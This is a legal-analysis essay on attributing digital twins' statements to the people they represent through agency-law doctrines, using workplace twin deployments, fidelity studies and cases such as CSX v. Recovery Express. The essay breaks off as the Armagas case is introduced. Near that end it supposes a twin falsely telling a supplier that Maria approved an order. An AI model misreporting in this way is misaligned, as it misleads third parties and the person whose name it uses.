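# Apparent authority and ratification in agency law as a model for attributing a digital twin's statements to the person it represents

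## What a digital twin is and how agency law attributes one person's words to another

A digital twin is software that is built from a person's messages, documents and meetings and answers other people in that person's place. Courts use agency law to decide when one person's words or acts count legally as another's. In the textbook *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, Kleinberger (2011) gives the example of a law school whose director of admissions signs an offer letter. The offer is the school's, even though the school itself never wrote or signed anything. Two rules of agency law bear most directly on twins. Apparent authority lets an outsider hold a person to what a representative said, if that person gave the outsider good reason to think the representative was authorized to say it. Ratification lets a person adopt, after the fact, something that somebody did in their name without permission.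 Both rules developed around clerks, brokers and attorneys, and it is not obvious how far they apply to software.

The word "twin" comes from engineering, where it means a computer model of a physical thing, updated with data from the real one. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to minds and distinguish two uses. In the first, a clinic might consult a model of a patient to guess how he would react to a treatment. Agency law has little to do with that model, because it doesn't speak to anyone on the patient's behalf. In the second, the twin acts as a proxy. Their hypothetical designer, Maya, has a twin made from her emails, meeting transcripts, calendar and past decisions. It drafts her replies, settles scheduling conflicts and eventually sits in on minor meetings. Colleagues start treating it as Maya for routine purposes, and it commits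 her to deadlines she would have questioned.

Designers of digital twins disagree about how much a twin should do. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on software that imitates individuals, describes future twins that "communicate and act with authentic representation", attending routine meetings and drafting email. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, want a twin that stands in for an absent colleague but never impersonates her or commits her to anything. That rule is sensible, but it is not visible to someone who gets a reply under the absent person's name.

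### Scripted avatars and twins that compose their own answers

The Swiss bank UBS sends clients videos in which a lifelike double of one of its analysts presents research. *European bank UBS is seeing strong demand for AI-generated video avatars* (Prakash, 2025) reports that software turns the analyst's reports into a script, which the analyst approves before the avatar reads it out. Swissinfo's *UBS deploys AI analyst clones* adds that nothing using an analyst's avatar goes to clients without that analyst's approval. So if a client later complains about a sentence in the video, it is easy to attribute to the analyst, who approved it. This is true even if a language model drafted the sentence, just as it would be if a junior colleague had.

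Lennybot, the double of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, works differently. It holds about 100 conversations a day, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The reporter, Sarah Kessler, called it for advice on an imaginary peanut brittle company. In a voice much like Rachitsky's, it asked who her customer was. When she answered "children", it replied that she was really selling to their parents. Rachitsky had not seen that reply before she heard it, and had at most approved the material and instructions the software used to compose it.

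Scripted avatars and generative twins can both have realistic faces. Harvard Business School offers students video avatars that look like its professors, but these belong with Lennybot because they ask follow-up questions and give advice. The difference that matters for attribution is whether a person approved the particular words before the listener received them. Someone has done so for a scripted avatar but not for a generative twin, so anyone who wants to attribute the twin's words to a person needs another basis for doing so.

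A generative twin sometimes repeats a sentence the person wrote and sometimes infers what she would probably think. Andersson and Elmqvist point out that listeners can't tell which it is doing from the label "this is a twin," and they suggest that the software show the source document when there is one.

### Maria, Tom and the supplier

Suppose Maria, an engineer, has a generative twin that answers under her name. Her colleague Tom asks it whether a certain valve is cleared for 10 bar of pressure. The twin answers yes, but Maria's records list 6 bar. Tom orders 200 valves at $300 each, the valves are useless for the job, and the $60,000 is lost.

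In a second version, a supplier outside the company asks the twin whether an order is confirmed, gets a yes, and starts production.

Andersson and Elmqvist list three possible explanations when a colleague doubts a twin's answer. In Tom's case, the software's representation of Maria may be incomplete, Tom may not know what Maria thinks about this valve, or the answer may be a language model fabrication. These look the same to Tom. The paper's analysis is based on design conversations, not experiments, but it matters legally because several of the doctrines below depend on whether the listener's belief was reasonable. The twin's bare yes gave Tom nothing to check, whereas a reply that showed him the line in the record would have stopped him.

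### Principal, agent and third party

An agency dispute involves a principal, an agent who acts on the principal's behalf, and a third party with whom the agent deals. The third party, or sometimes the principal, wants a court to treat what the agent said as if the principal had said it.

American lawyers mostly take their definitions from the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute, a private law-reform body, published it in 2006, and it is not a statute. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* credits the successive Restatements with making agency law more uniform across the states, and notes that outcomes are often the same even in the seven states with their own agency codes. DeMott was the reporter for the third Restatement and so is assessing a project she worked on, though there seems to be no rival text.

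The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) reproduces the official definition of agency (§1.01). Agency is a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. It arises when the principal shows the agent that the agent is to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees. For example, if an art collector asks a broker to bid for her at an auction and he agrees, she can then change his instructions during the sale, or dismiss him.

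Software cannot meet the requirement of agreement. Kleinberger states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as a go-between. The usual alternative is to treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it. The doctrines below therefore apply to Maria's twin by analogy, or through a human being or company behind it.

In the workplace, Maria is herself an agent, because she works on her employer's behalf and under its control. The employer owes the supplier something only if the twin's yes counts as Maria's and Maria's yes counts as the employer's, or if the twin's yes counts directly as the employer's. An argument for attributing the twin's yes to Maria can succeed even if the argument for attributing Maria's yes to the employer fails, and the reverse is also possible.

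### Four ways to attribute a statement

An agent has actual authority (§2.01) when, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, based on the principal's manifestations (words or conduct that convey what she wants). Kleinberger stresses that the agent must actually hold this belief and that it must be reasonable. If the collector tells the broker to bid no more than $25,000 on any item, the broker has actual authority to bid $20,000 but not $40,000.

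Apparent authority (§2.03) depends on the third party's belief. H2O's *Apparent Authority* (2024), a page of notes in an open casebook, explains that the third party must reasonably believe that the actor has authority, and that this belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations". Suppose the collector writes to the auction house that the broker will bid for her, but doesn't mention her $25,000 limit. If he bids $40,000, the bid binds her and the auction house can insist on that price. The broker had the power to bind her but no right to exceed her limit, so he is answerable to her for the bid.

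The most important requirement is that the belief be traceable to something the principal did. Kleinberger imagines a well-dressed salesman who sells burial insurance using forged Acme company brochures. The buyer's belief may be reasonable, but Acme owes nothing because it did nothing to produce that belief. Federal juries in the western United States are given the same rule in the Ninth Circuit's model instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*, under which the alleged agent's own acts can never suffice. A message from the twin saying that it speaks for Maria would therefore not establish apparent authority. Maria or her employer must have done something to produce the belief, such as putting her name on the replies or telling staff to take their questions to the twin.

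It also matters what the person represented conveyed. Rachitsky tells people who want his advice to ask Lennybot. That invites them to take Lennybot's advice seriously, but it would be a stretch to read it as notice that Lennybot may sign contracts for him.

Courts disagree on whether the third party must also have been harmed by relying on the appearance of authority. Many jurisdictions and the Ninth Circuit instruction require such harm, but the second and third Restatements do not. A supplier who has already started production would probably meet either standard, and Kleinberger remarks that a claimant who lost nothing rarely has a claim worth pursuing.

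Under §2.03, apparent authority is a power held by "an agent or other actor", so it can exist without an agency relationship, as when the collector dismisses the broker and forgets to tell the auction house. The drafters seem to have had people and organisations in mind as the "other actor", rather than programs such as digital twins, because the section on who may hold such power (§3.05) begins "Any person".

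Estoppel (§2.05) applies to a person who made no manifestation of authority. She cannot deny the agency if a third party justifiably believed that a transaction was on her account and changed position to its detriment because of that belief. She must also have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known of it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. For example, the collector would be estopped if she learned that a stranger was bidding in her name and said nothing, and the auction house turned another buyer away because of those bids. The supplier could fall back on estoppel if Maria had never told anyone to use the twin but knew that suppliers were using it. The section fits Tom's case poorly, since he was asking for a pressure rating and not making a deal on Maria's account.

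Ratification authorizes an act after it has been done. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) quotes §4.01(1), which defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another" and gives that act the effect it would have had with actual authority. For example, the broker buys a sketch in the collector's name without any instructions, and the collector hears the price and terms, decides to keep it and pays. Under the other doctrines a court looks only at the moment of the act, but for ratification it also looks at the later moment when the principal approved. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, the principal must know all material facts and her assent must identify the conduct she is accepting. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires jurors to find a "conscious and affirmative decision". A general remark from Maria that her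 twin is doing a fine job would fall well short of these requirements.

*A Theory of Agency Law* (Dalley, 2011) argues that a principal should be liable even when an agent disobeys, because a person who chooses to do business through an agent takes the benefits of that choice and so must bear its foreseeable consequences. Dalley calls agency a "technology" that extends what one person can do, and thinks the law should assign the consequences to the person they originated with. This reasoning applies fairly well to digital twins, up to a point. In Dalley's cases, the person who chose the agent is normally also the person whose name the agent uses. With a twin, they may be different people. If Maria's employer sets up a twin from her records, the employer makes the choice and gets most of the benefit, but the twin replies in Maria's name.

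### Being bound to a deal and paying for a false statement

Attribution settles only whose statement it was. Kleinberger describes agency law as usually playing a supporting role. It attributes a clerk's words to the clerk's employer, and then contract law or tort law (the law of civil wrongs) determines their legal effect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) makes a similar division, covering attribution in its first volume and contracts and torts as separate subjects in its second.

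If the yes counts as the company's, the supplier's claim depends on whether that yes accepted or confirmed the order under contract law. If it did, the company has to take the goods or pay for breaking the contract. The supplier doesn't have to show that anyone lied or was careless, because its claim is that there was a deal.

A claim over a false statement needs more than attribution. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of a seller who tells customers that a friend will help sell a bike. The friend claims that the bike is pure vibranium, a metal from comic books, and the seller is liable for the fraud because the friend used apparent authority to commit it (§7.08). A principal may also be liable because she authorised or ratified the wrong (§7.04), was careless in choosing or supervising the agent (§7.05), or employed the wrongdoer, who was acting within the scope of the job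 (§7.07). All of these grounds except carelessness require that someone committed a tort for which the principal is then liable. If the friend had made an honest and careful mistake about the bike, it would not be fraud, even if the mistake were attributed to the seller.

If the company shows that no one ever gave outsiders reason to think the twin could confirm orders, there is no contract and the company does not owe the price. The supplier might still argue that the company carelessly let a false answer go out under an engineer's name, and claim the cost of the materials it cut in reliance on that answer. That claim would be for a smaller sum, under a different legal theory, and would require proof of fault.

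Tom's case raises only the second question. He wanted a fact, and the twin's "yes" was a representation, a statement of fact on which another may rely. The only contract involved is between the company and the valve seller, and if ordering valves was part of Tom's job, that contract is valid whatever the twin answered. The remaining question is who should be responsible for the wrong figure. It is complicated because Tom and Maria have the same employer, and the $60,000 was that employer's money.

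For this reason, "Is the twin Maria's agent?" is a poor question. Kleinberger advises lawyers always to name the consequence they have in mind and ask whether X is Y's agent for that purpose. The answer may differ between confirming an order and stating a pressure rating.

Several parties might bear the loss. Maria's name was on the reply, and perhaps she switched the twin on. Her employer gained from the quick answers and may have had the better chance to test the system. The vendor built software that produced a yes from a record that gave 6 bar. Tom, or the supplier, acted on one word without checking. A human assistant in the twin's place could also bear it, since according to H2O an agent is always liable for the agent's own torts, but software has no money and nobody can sue it.

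Bonagiri and colleagues predict that when this goes wrong, people will ordinarily blame Maya because the twin acted as her, and the platform will deny responsibility because the model adapted to her data. People who might work alongside such systems expect much the same. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports on six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers invented stories about AI clones of managers. Because the stories are invented, they show what people fear rather than what happens in offices. One manager imagined returning to work to find himself blamed for things his clone had said. A worker imagined that a revision based on a clone's advice had backfired, and expected to be "the one who takes the fall".

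## Twins at work: Bloor Research, Circle, Viven and the avatar of a former employee

Several companies already let employees ask a colleague's twin questions. Attributing a wrong answer to the colleague or the company requires a manifestation by one of them. So it matters who deployed the twin and what they told its users.

### Digital Richard and the "Jeremy Allaire skill"

Richard Skellett, chief analyst at the technology consultancy Bloor Research, built his own digital twin. According to Mortgage Professional America's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, he used ChatGPT to capture his meetings, research and presentations, along with the way he reasons through a problem. The twin, Digital Richard, answers in text at any hour. Skellett's colleagues now go to the twin and rarely come to him directly, and he seems happy with that. "This is really me, absolutely live," he said, adding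 that he would hardly ever disagree with its choices.

It is hard to imagine a clearer endorsement from a represented person, but a client who never read the interview can't trace a belief to it. She would need something more direct, such as an email from Skellett telling her to ask Digital Richard. It is also unclear how much he is endorsing. He says that the twin makes choices but doesn't make decisions, which is little help to a client who wants to know whether it can agree a fee.

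Bloor now offers a "Digital Me" to every new employee. One analyst used a twin to retire in stages. The BBC reports that the company also used a marketing employee's twin during her maternity leave and didn't hire a temporary replacement. If a manager tells the team to send its questions to an absent employee's twin, the obvious manifestation is the employer's, because the manager speaks for the company. The employee may have only accepted a twin, which is different from telling colleagues to treat its answers as hers. Skellett told the BBC that having a Digital Me is "not optional if you want to operate effectively". The less choice an employee has about having a twin, the less colleagues can infer from her participation about what she wants.

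Kaelyn Lowmaster, who studies the future of work at the research firm Gartner, wonders whether she or the managers who chose to use the tool would be responsible for a false statement by a "Digital Kaelyn" in a research note. Anjali Malik, a UK employment lawyer, told Mortgage Professional America that the employer will usually be responsible. She expects the law to treat the software much like any other tool, or like an employee doing her job. That prediction is sensible for bad advice to a client, but it doesn't help much with Tom's valves, where the employer already bears the loss.

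Jeremy Allaire is the chief executive of Circle, which issues stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value). The Straits Times reports that he used Anthropic's model Claude to build his digital twin from his podcast interviews, his public writing and internal communications. He first used it to draft text, then opened the "Jeremy Allaire skill" to more than 1,000 employees and described it as available to everyone in the company "who wants to have a dialogue with me".

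Allaire is the represented person and, as chief executive, also speaks for Circle, so an employee who can trace a belief to him can trace it to the company too. But he said that people can use the skill on their own before they bring something to him, which implies that he still makes the decision. Suppose an employee asks the skill whether Allaire would like a proposal, gets a yes, and spends two weeks polishing it. She can fairly say that he invited her to ask. His statement gives her much less support if she takes the same yes as approval of a $50,000 budget.

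### Viven's twins for absent coworkers

The startup Viven sells twins to whole companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Viven raises $35M to create digital twins* (2025) describes a customized language model for each employee, which draws on emails, meeting notes and recordings, chat threads and internal documents. The twins are meant to spare colleagues from waiting for someone who is sick or on vacation. Early customers include the consulting firm Genpact, which has deployed the twins across its leadership teams. Viven co-founder Ashutosh Garg said you can talk to a colleague's twin "as if you're talking to that person".

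That is a strong statement, but it comes from the vendor. Viven is not the principal of anyone at Genpact, and it can't give Genpact's employees authority by advertising that they have it. In this respect Garg's remark resembles the forged Acme brochures in Kleinberger's example. But Acme had done nothing, while an employer that buys Viven's product has chosen to give it to its staff. If the employer also forwards the vendor's introductory text to everyone, it has arguably adopted the claim.

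The Josh Bersin Company's *Arriving Now….. The Digital Twin* (2025) gives the view of a customer, a research and advisory firm of about 45 people, all of whom have Viven twins. Its account is unusually concrete, though it ends by inviting readers to contact the firm or Viven. Josh Bersin, the founder, writes that he could ask the chief financial officer's twin for the accounts receivable, or a co-founder's twin about the status of a client relationship. Many of the customer success staff ask Bersin's own twin for advice, and he is pleased that he doesn't have to get on the phone.

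If Bersin has told those staff what he tells his readers, they can cite his own statements. Someone who relies on the finance chief's twin has a weaker claim against the finance chief personally, because the firm decided that everyone would have a twin. The claimant's best argument is that the firm presented the twin as a source of financial information. Only Bersin's colleagues rely on the twins' answers now, but he also imagines letting clients question the twins. Clients would be third parties from outside the firm, and could claim that a twin had agreed to something.

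Viven's controls give a user some further evidence of what the represented person wanted. Foundation Capital's *Announcing our investment in Viven*, an investor's enthusiastic account, explains that an employee can limit the twin to certain colleagues for certain topics, and that the organisation has its own controls. If Maria opened her twin to the valve team and Tom is on that team, he can infer that she was willing to let him ask it questions. He can't infer much if she never changed the default settings. In either case, permission to ask the twin a question doesn't include permission to treat its answer as a commitment.

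The twins also adjust their answers to the person asking, which Viven calls pairwise context. Foundation Capital's example is a head of sales who would describe the quarter differently to the chief executive and to a board member. People do this too, but it makes a twin's answers harder to check. If Tom and a colleague ask Maria's twin the same question and get different replies, they can't easily tell whether an error or a privacy rule caused the difference. Citations are a better check, and Foundation Capital reports that answers link back to the original email or document. Viven also logs every query, and employees can see who asked their twin what. This access matters when deciding whether a person knew enough to ratify an answer.

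### A job candidate's own twin

Garg has launched a second product, TwinCafe, where the principal is much easier to identify. According to *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026), job seekers upload a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and work samples, and get a link to a twin that recruiters can question. Garg expects candidates to put the link at the top of their résumés. He wants recruiters to check facts with the twin, so that the real interview can focus on the person.

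The candidate chooses the documents and sends the link to the recruiter directly, not through an employer, hoping to get the job. If the twin tells the recruiter that she managed twelve people when she managed four, the recruiter can point out that she sent the link when both of them expected questions about her work history. She would find it hard to argue that the twin was speaking for somebody else. She might still have a defence to a fraud claim, since she never saw the statement and may not have known that it was false.

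The twins at Bersin's firm and the maternity-leave twin at Bloor are less simple cases, because the employer deployed them. A user who says "Maria told me" may have a manifestation from Maria's employer but none from Maria.

### When the person leaves and the twin stays

After an employee resigned from a video game media company in Shandong, China, the company kept an avatar that imitates the employee's work habits and conversations. People's Daily's *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (2026) reports, citing an anonymous source at the company, that the former employee consented. The avatar answers routine questions, organises spreadsheets, prepares slides and sends calendar invitations. An on-screen greeting introduces it to staff as the digital avatar of a former employee and invites them to ask questions at any time.

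People's Daily traces the technology to colleague.skill, an open-source tool that the researcher Zhou Tianyi wrote in four hours. Users upload a colleague's chat logs, weekly reports and presentations, and get an agent that imitates how the colleague worked and wrote. Within days of its success, the product manager Deng Xiaoxian released a tool that rewrites an employee's files so that they look complete but lack the important knowledge. An avatar made from such files would have gaps that the employer doesn't know about and that coworkers would be even less likely to notice.

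A resignation normally ends an employee's actual authority to act for the company, but it doesn't automatically end apparent authority. Under §3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. Lawyers call this lingering apparent authority. For example, a broker can still have apparent authority after being dismissed if the client forgot to tell the auction house.

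Suppose Maria's twin confirms three orders from the supplier in the spring, and the company fills all three. Maria resigns in June. In July the supplier, unaware that she has left, asks the twin about a fourth order, and the twin confirms it. If Maria had sent that confirmation herself from home, the company could be bound because it hadn't told the supplier she had left. With the twin, the company is also still running the software under her name. The supplier can cite that as a current manifestation by the company, so it may not need to rely on §3.11.

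The section matters more if the twin leaves with the person. Skellett thinks a twin belongs to the individual, because "Your employer's renting you," and says a former employer could go on renting the digital version. The Josh Bersin Company takes nearly the opposite view, that work done for a company belongs to the company, and sees twins as a way to retain what departing people know. Bloor's research director calls the question unsettled. Hamilton, in *‘Digital Me’ is turning human capability into corporate assets*, urges human resources departments to help decide who owns the value of a twin that outlasts a job. If Maria took her twin to a new employer and the supplier kept asking it about old orders, her former company would have no control over the replies. The company could still be bound by them for a while, because the supplier would have no reason to think anything had changed.

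Lingering authority lasts as long as the third party can reasonably believe the agent still has authority, so the company has to make sure the third party learns that authority has ended. Courts have traditionally expected direct notice to people who had dealt with the agent and accepted a public announcement for everyone else. An email to the supplier would be enough if it gave the date Maria left, stated that her twin can no longer confirm orders, and named the person who can. Switching off the twin's ability to confirm orders would be even safer.

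A coworker who reads the Shandong avatar's greeting can't reasonably think that the former employee endorses its current answers. But the greeting also invites questions at any time, which a coworker could fairly take as the company's assurance that the answers are fit to use. Someone who only receives a calendar invitation from the avatar may never see the greeting.

### How closely twins match their people

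The largest tests comparing twins' answers with those of the people they represent have used surveys. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,058 Americans, who each spent nearly two and a half hours answering questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. The researchers gave a language model part of each person's answers and had it predict the rest. The twins' predictions scored 71.7% for agreement with the people's actual answers. The same people scored 81.7% for agreement with themselves when they answered the questions again, so the twins reached about 88% of human consistency.

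That doesn't show how well the model would have done without knowing anything about the person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by a mostly Columbia University team that includes Toubia, makes that comparison. In it, 1,784 people from the same panel took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a certain job. Each person's twin, which had all of that person's earlier answers, then took the same studies.

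They calculated accuracy for each answer as

$$1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{twin's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A separate correlation for each outcome shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
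|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers (the twin) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means the twins' answers were off by about 1.5 points on average. The same model with no information about the person was off by about 1.6 points. A correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers were also closer to the uninformed model's answers than to those of the people they represented.

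Some of the twins' errors would matter in an office. The twins tended to answer questions that had a correct answer perfectly, even when the people they represented did not. A twin of Maria might therefore give a confident textbook answer to a question the real Maria would have checked first. The twins were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people were. But they were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so a twin of an engineer may be somewhat more accurate than average.

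Better models may fix some of this. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. They also trained a conventional prediction program on the same personal data and as many as 650 people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests much of the problem is in the records, which may not contain enough information to predict how a person will answer something new.

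Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, where they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the earlier twins and added a study of political attitudes that they expected to be easier. Twins could reproduce the average effect in a group while revealing little about which people differed from the average. Shuffling the twins' answers at random among their owners, for example, would leave the group average unchanged, but Maria's twin might then give Tom's opinion. Newer models and fuller records improved some measures but did not reliably solve this problem.

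*Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that comes closer to office work. The researchers replayed 137 recorded meetings in which four people with assigned roles design a remote control, with software standing in for one participant. The software learned about that person from the first 60% of the meeting. For 1,126 occasions in the rest of the meetings when the person had made a substantive point, the researchers checked whether the software made the same point at about the right time. A language model that worked from the transcript alone did so on 26.1% of these occasions and stayed silent on 51.4%. A system that kept track of open questions and each person's position did so on 52.2%. The same system reached 73.6% in 10 real research meetings, based on only 47 occasions.

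Made-up facts were rare in the 137 meetings, at 0.6%, but in 45.3% of cases the better system spoke and received no credit. Sometimes it was late or left out a qualification, and sometimes it made a different point that the person's briefing supported. That last error complicates attribution because the stand-in makes a point the person didn't make in the meeting, and a check for made-up facts wouldn't catch it.

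A twin can also pass a question to the person it represents. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes twins of crowd workers that answered only when the model gave an answer a probability above 75%. They answered 51.1% of the questions and passed the rest to the workers. If Maria's twin had worked this way, it might have passed Tom's question to her, though a model can give a wrong answer a high probability.

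### What a user can reasonably believe

None of these error rates would by itself defeat apparent authority, which requires a reasonable belief that the twin is authorized to answer. People can reasonably believe this about a source that makes mistakes, and companies are often bound by what error-prone clerks say. Accuracy bears more directly on whether Tom was justified in relying on the content of the answer, which also depends heavily on the kind of question.

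If Tom asks whether Maria would accept a cheaper supplier, he is asking for her judgment on something new, which is roughly what the surveys tested. The results suggest that he should treat the reply as a guess about someone like Maria. If he asks what pressure rating her records give, the surveys offer little guidance, because the twins had to predict new answers and had no document to look them up in. A twin might be far more reliable at looking up a rating, but it might also misread the file, as Maria's did.

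Tom has probably never read any of this research, and a court would be more interested in what people in his position know and have heard at work. Skellett says of Digital Richard, "It's actually better than me, in all seriousness." If Skellett tells his colleagues that, he can hardly complain later that they should have been more sceptical. An employer that knows about the research and rolls out twins without any warning is also more open to the claim that it carelessly caused a false belief.

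Users can't make up for a missing warning by reading closely. In a field experiment at a firm, Choudhury (2024) had employees guess whether answers came from their chief executive or from an AI that had learned from his past communications. They identified the AI's answers correctly 59% of the time. When they believed an answer came from the AI, they rated it less helpful, whoever had written it. So people seem to discount a twin's answers, provided someone tells them it is a twin.

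Experience might not help either. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that people learn where a system fails by comparing its output with the truth, and that a represented person's colleagues can't independently check what she really thinks. This is probably overstated, since colleagues can ask her, and can look up a pressure rating without her. But the worry is fair at Bloor, where people rarely go to Skellett any more and so have few chances to notice Digital Richard's mistakes about him.

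The missing evidence is about decisions at work. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, separates the quality of a twin's work from its fidelity to a particular person. If Maria wrongly believed that the valve could take 10 bar and her twin correctly answered 6, the twin would be competent but unfaithful, and Tom would have been better off with its answer. The survey proposes testing a twin on unseen decisions that the person made from comparable information. Maria's employer could do this fairly easily by taking 100 questions that colleagues asked her last year, hiding her replies from the twin, and comparing its answers with hers. If the employer then gave staff separate results for questions of fact and questions of judgment, Tom would have some idea of how far to trust a bare yes.

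## CSX v. Recovery Express: what a company e-mail address tells outsiders

The supplier who asked Maria's twin about his order has to show that Maria or her employer gave him reason to think the twin could confirm an order. Figures on how accurate twins are do little to help him show this, and he may have nothing to point to except a reply from an e-mail address at her company. *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc* (2006), a decision of the federal District Court in Massachusetts, considered whether such an address is enough. Gelman (2006) noted in *Email address domain name alone not sufficient to cloak agent* that it was apparently the first ruling on the question.

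In August 2003, Len Whitehead of CSX, which sells old railcars and parts, received an email from a stranger named Albert Arillotta, sent from albert@recoveryexpress.com. Arillotta got Whitehead's first name wrong, used almost no punctuation, and wrote that he was "from interstate demolition and recovery express" and wanted to buy railcars for scrap. After some phone calls, CSX let him have them. According to Recovery Express, he took the cars apart in CSX's railyard and carried them away. CSX sent invoices for $115,757.36, Arillotta's cheque bounced, and CSX sued Recovery Express.

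Recovery replied that Arillotta had never worked there. He was a partner in Interstate Demolition, a new company in which two of Recovery's officers had a personal interest. The officers had let Interstate share Recovery's offices, phones and apparently its email. Interstate no longer existed, so CSX could hope to collect only from Recovery, but CSX had no evidence that Recovery had received the railcars or any money from them. Judge Young gave judgment for Recovery without a trial.

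### What CSX could trace to Recovery

CSX had to show that Recovery had made a manifestation, that CSX's belief in Arillotta's authority was traceable to it, and that the belief was reasonable for this particular purchase. CSX could show the first because Recovery had issued the e-mail address. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, interprets this as a sign to outsiders that Recovery had some association with Arillotta, though not of what kind.

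Most of CSX's other evidence failed because it did not come from Recovery. Arillotta's email gave a street address, phone number and fax number that he and Recovery both used, but the judge called these "red herrings" because Whitehead got them from Arillotta. CSX also mentioned Recovery's website, but nothing showed that Whitehead had relied on it before the deal. The supplier would have the same problem if, during a lawsuit, he obtained an internal memo telling staff that Maria's twin handles orders, because he had not seen it when he formed his belief months earlier.

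Apparent authority also requires the third party to have relied on what the principal conveyed. Corporate Law and Governance (2019) describes a Bermudian case in which a company's director signed an agreement to sell shares. The Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, held that he had no apparent authority to do so, partly because nobody had relied on any representation by the company.

The remaining evidence was the domain name, and Young held that no reasonable person could infer from it that Arillotta was allowed to buy the railcars. If an e-mail address were enough, every employee who had one, "down to the night watchman", could make the same contracts as the president. Young found no case in which a business card, a company car or company stationery had been enough by itself to create apparent authority. In a Minnesota case that reached the opposite result, the man's card called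 him a vice president, but he had also met the other party and directed the negotiations.

The answer might have been different for a smaller act. If Arillotta had only asked for a price list, Whitehead could reasonably have treated him as someone connected with Recovery and sent it. Similarly, a reply from Maria's company account makes it reasonable to think that the company lets the software answer routine questions, but it doesn't establish that the software can commit the company to an order.

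The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the result seems right. One of Young's reasons is weaker when applied to a digital twin. He thought the poor writing in the email should have made CSX more suspicious, but a twin built from Maria's correspondence may write exactly as she does. Her employer may have chosen that resemblance, and if so, the supplier can trace it to the employer too. Young also suggested that CSX could have asked for a purchase order, which is still good advice if the twin can't issue one.

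### Fuller's secret instructions

In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc* (1917), the company lost, having given its agent a recognisable job. It was promoting its phonographs with "tone tests", at which a singer performed a song and a phonograph then played the same song for comparison. The agent, Fuller, engaged the singers. His superior, Maxwell, had told him to promise payment only for weeks in which dealers booked the singer. Kidd, one of the singers, said Fuller had promised her $300 a week from October 15 to April 1, whether or not anyone booked her.

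The jury awarded her $6,885.45. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the award in *Thomas A. Edison, Inc. v. Kidd* (1917). The court thought it highly improbable that a popular singer would commit to one company for nearly six months with no guaranteed pay.

Judge Learned Hand, who heard the case first, held that Maxwell's limit made no difference. People who engaged singers for recitals customarily had power to promise unconditional pay, and a singer had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction. The tone tests were new, but they were still recitals. Hand added that companies delegate authority "to avoid constant recourse by third persons to the principal". Appointing Fuller would have had little point if every singer had checked her terms with Maxwell.

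Maria's employer might tell suppliers that her twin now handles orders, but privately set it to confirm only those under $10,000. If the twin then confirms a $40,000 order, *Kidd* suggests asking what people who handle orders at such companies usually confirm. Using software doesn't excuse the employer, just as the novelty of the tone tests was no excuse in *Kidd*. Hand's point about constant recourse to the principal also applies with some force, since companies buy twins so that people don't have to wait for the person. An employer that did so can't easily complain that the supplier didn't phone Maria.

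But Hand also reasoned that a principal who selects someone to act with discretion has vouched to some extent for that person's reliability. It is less clear what a company vouches for when it switches on a twin, and no settled custom defines what twins in purchasing departments may do. If most companies come to let twins answer questions but have a person confirm orders, a supplier who accepts a twin's confirmation will find it harder to show that he reasonably believed the twin had authority.

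Hand called estoppel a fiction where the principal had never communicated with the third party, and thought the liability survived for reasons of policy. The second Restatement (1958) had a separate category, "inherent agency power", for agents who could make the principal liable without actual or apparent authority. DeMott, in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine*, defends the third Restatement's decision to drop it. In her view, the category seemed necessary partly because earlier definitions of apparent authority were too narrow, and it risked binding a principal even when the third party had notice that the agent lacked authority. She treats *Kidd* as a case of apparent authority based on the position the company had given Fuller. So the supplier can't rely merely on the benefit Maria's employer gets from the twin, but he can point to the job the employer visibly gave the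 twin.

Apparent authority also protects third parties against opportunistic principals. DeMott observes that some principals authorise a deal, regret it, and then deny having authorised it, knowing that the third party can't prove what they told the agent. A supplier can't see how Maria's employer configured her twin. If steel prices fall after the twin confirms his order, and the company then claims that the twin was never meant to confirm orders, he can rely on what the company told him without having to prove how the twin was configured.

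### "I checked with Maria and she approves"

A twin might also tell the supplier that Maria has approved the order when nobody has asked her. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, considered this problem in *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas* (1986), also known as *The Ocean Frost*. English judges usually call apparent authority "ostensible authority".

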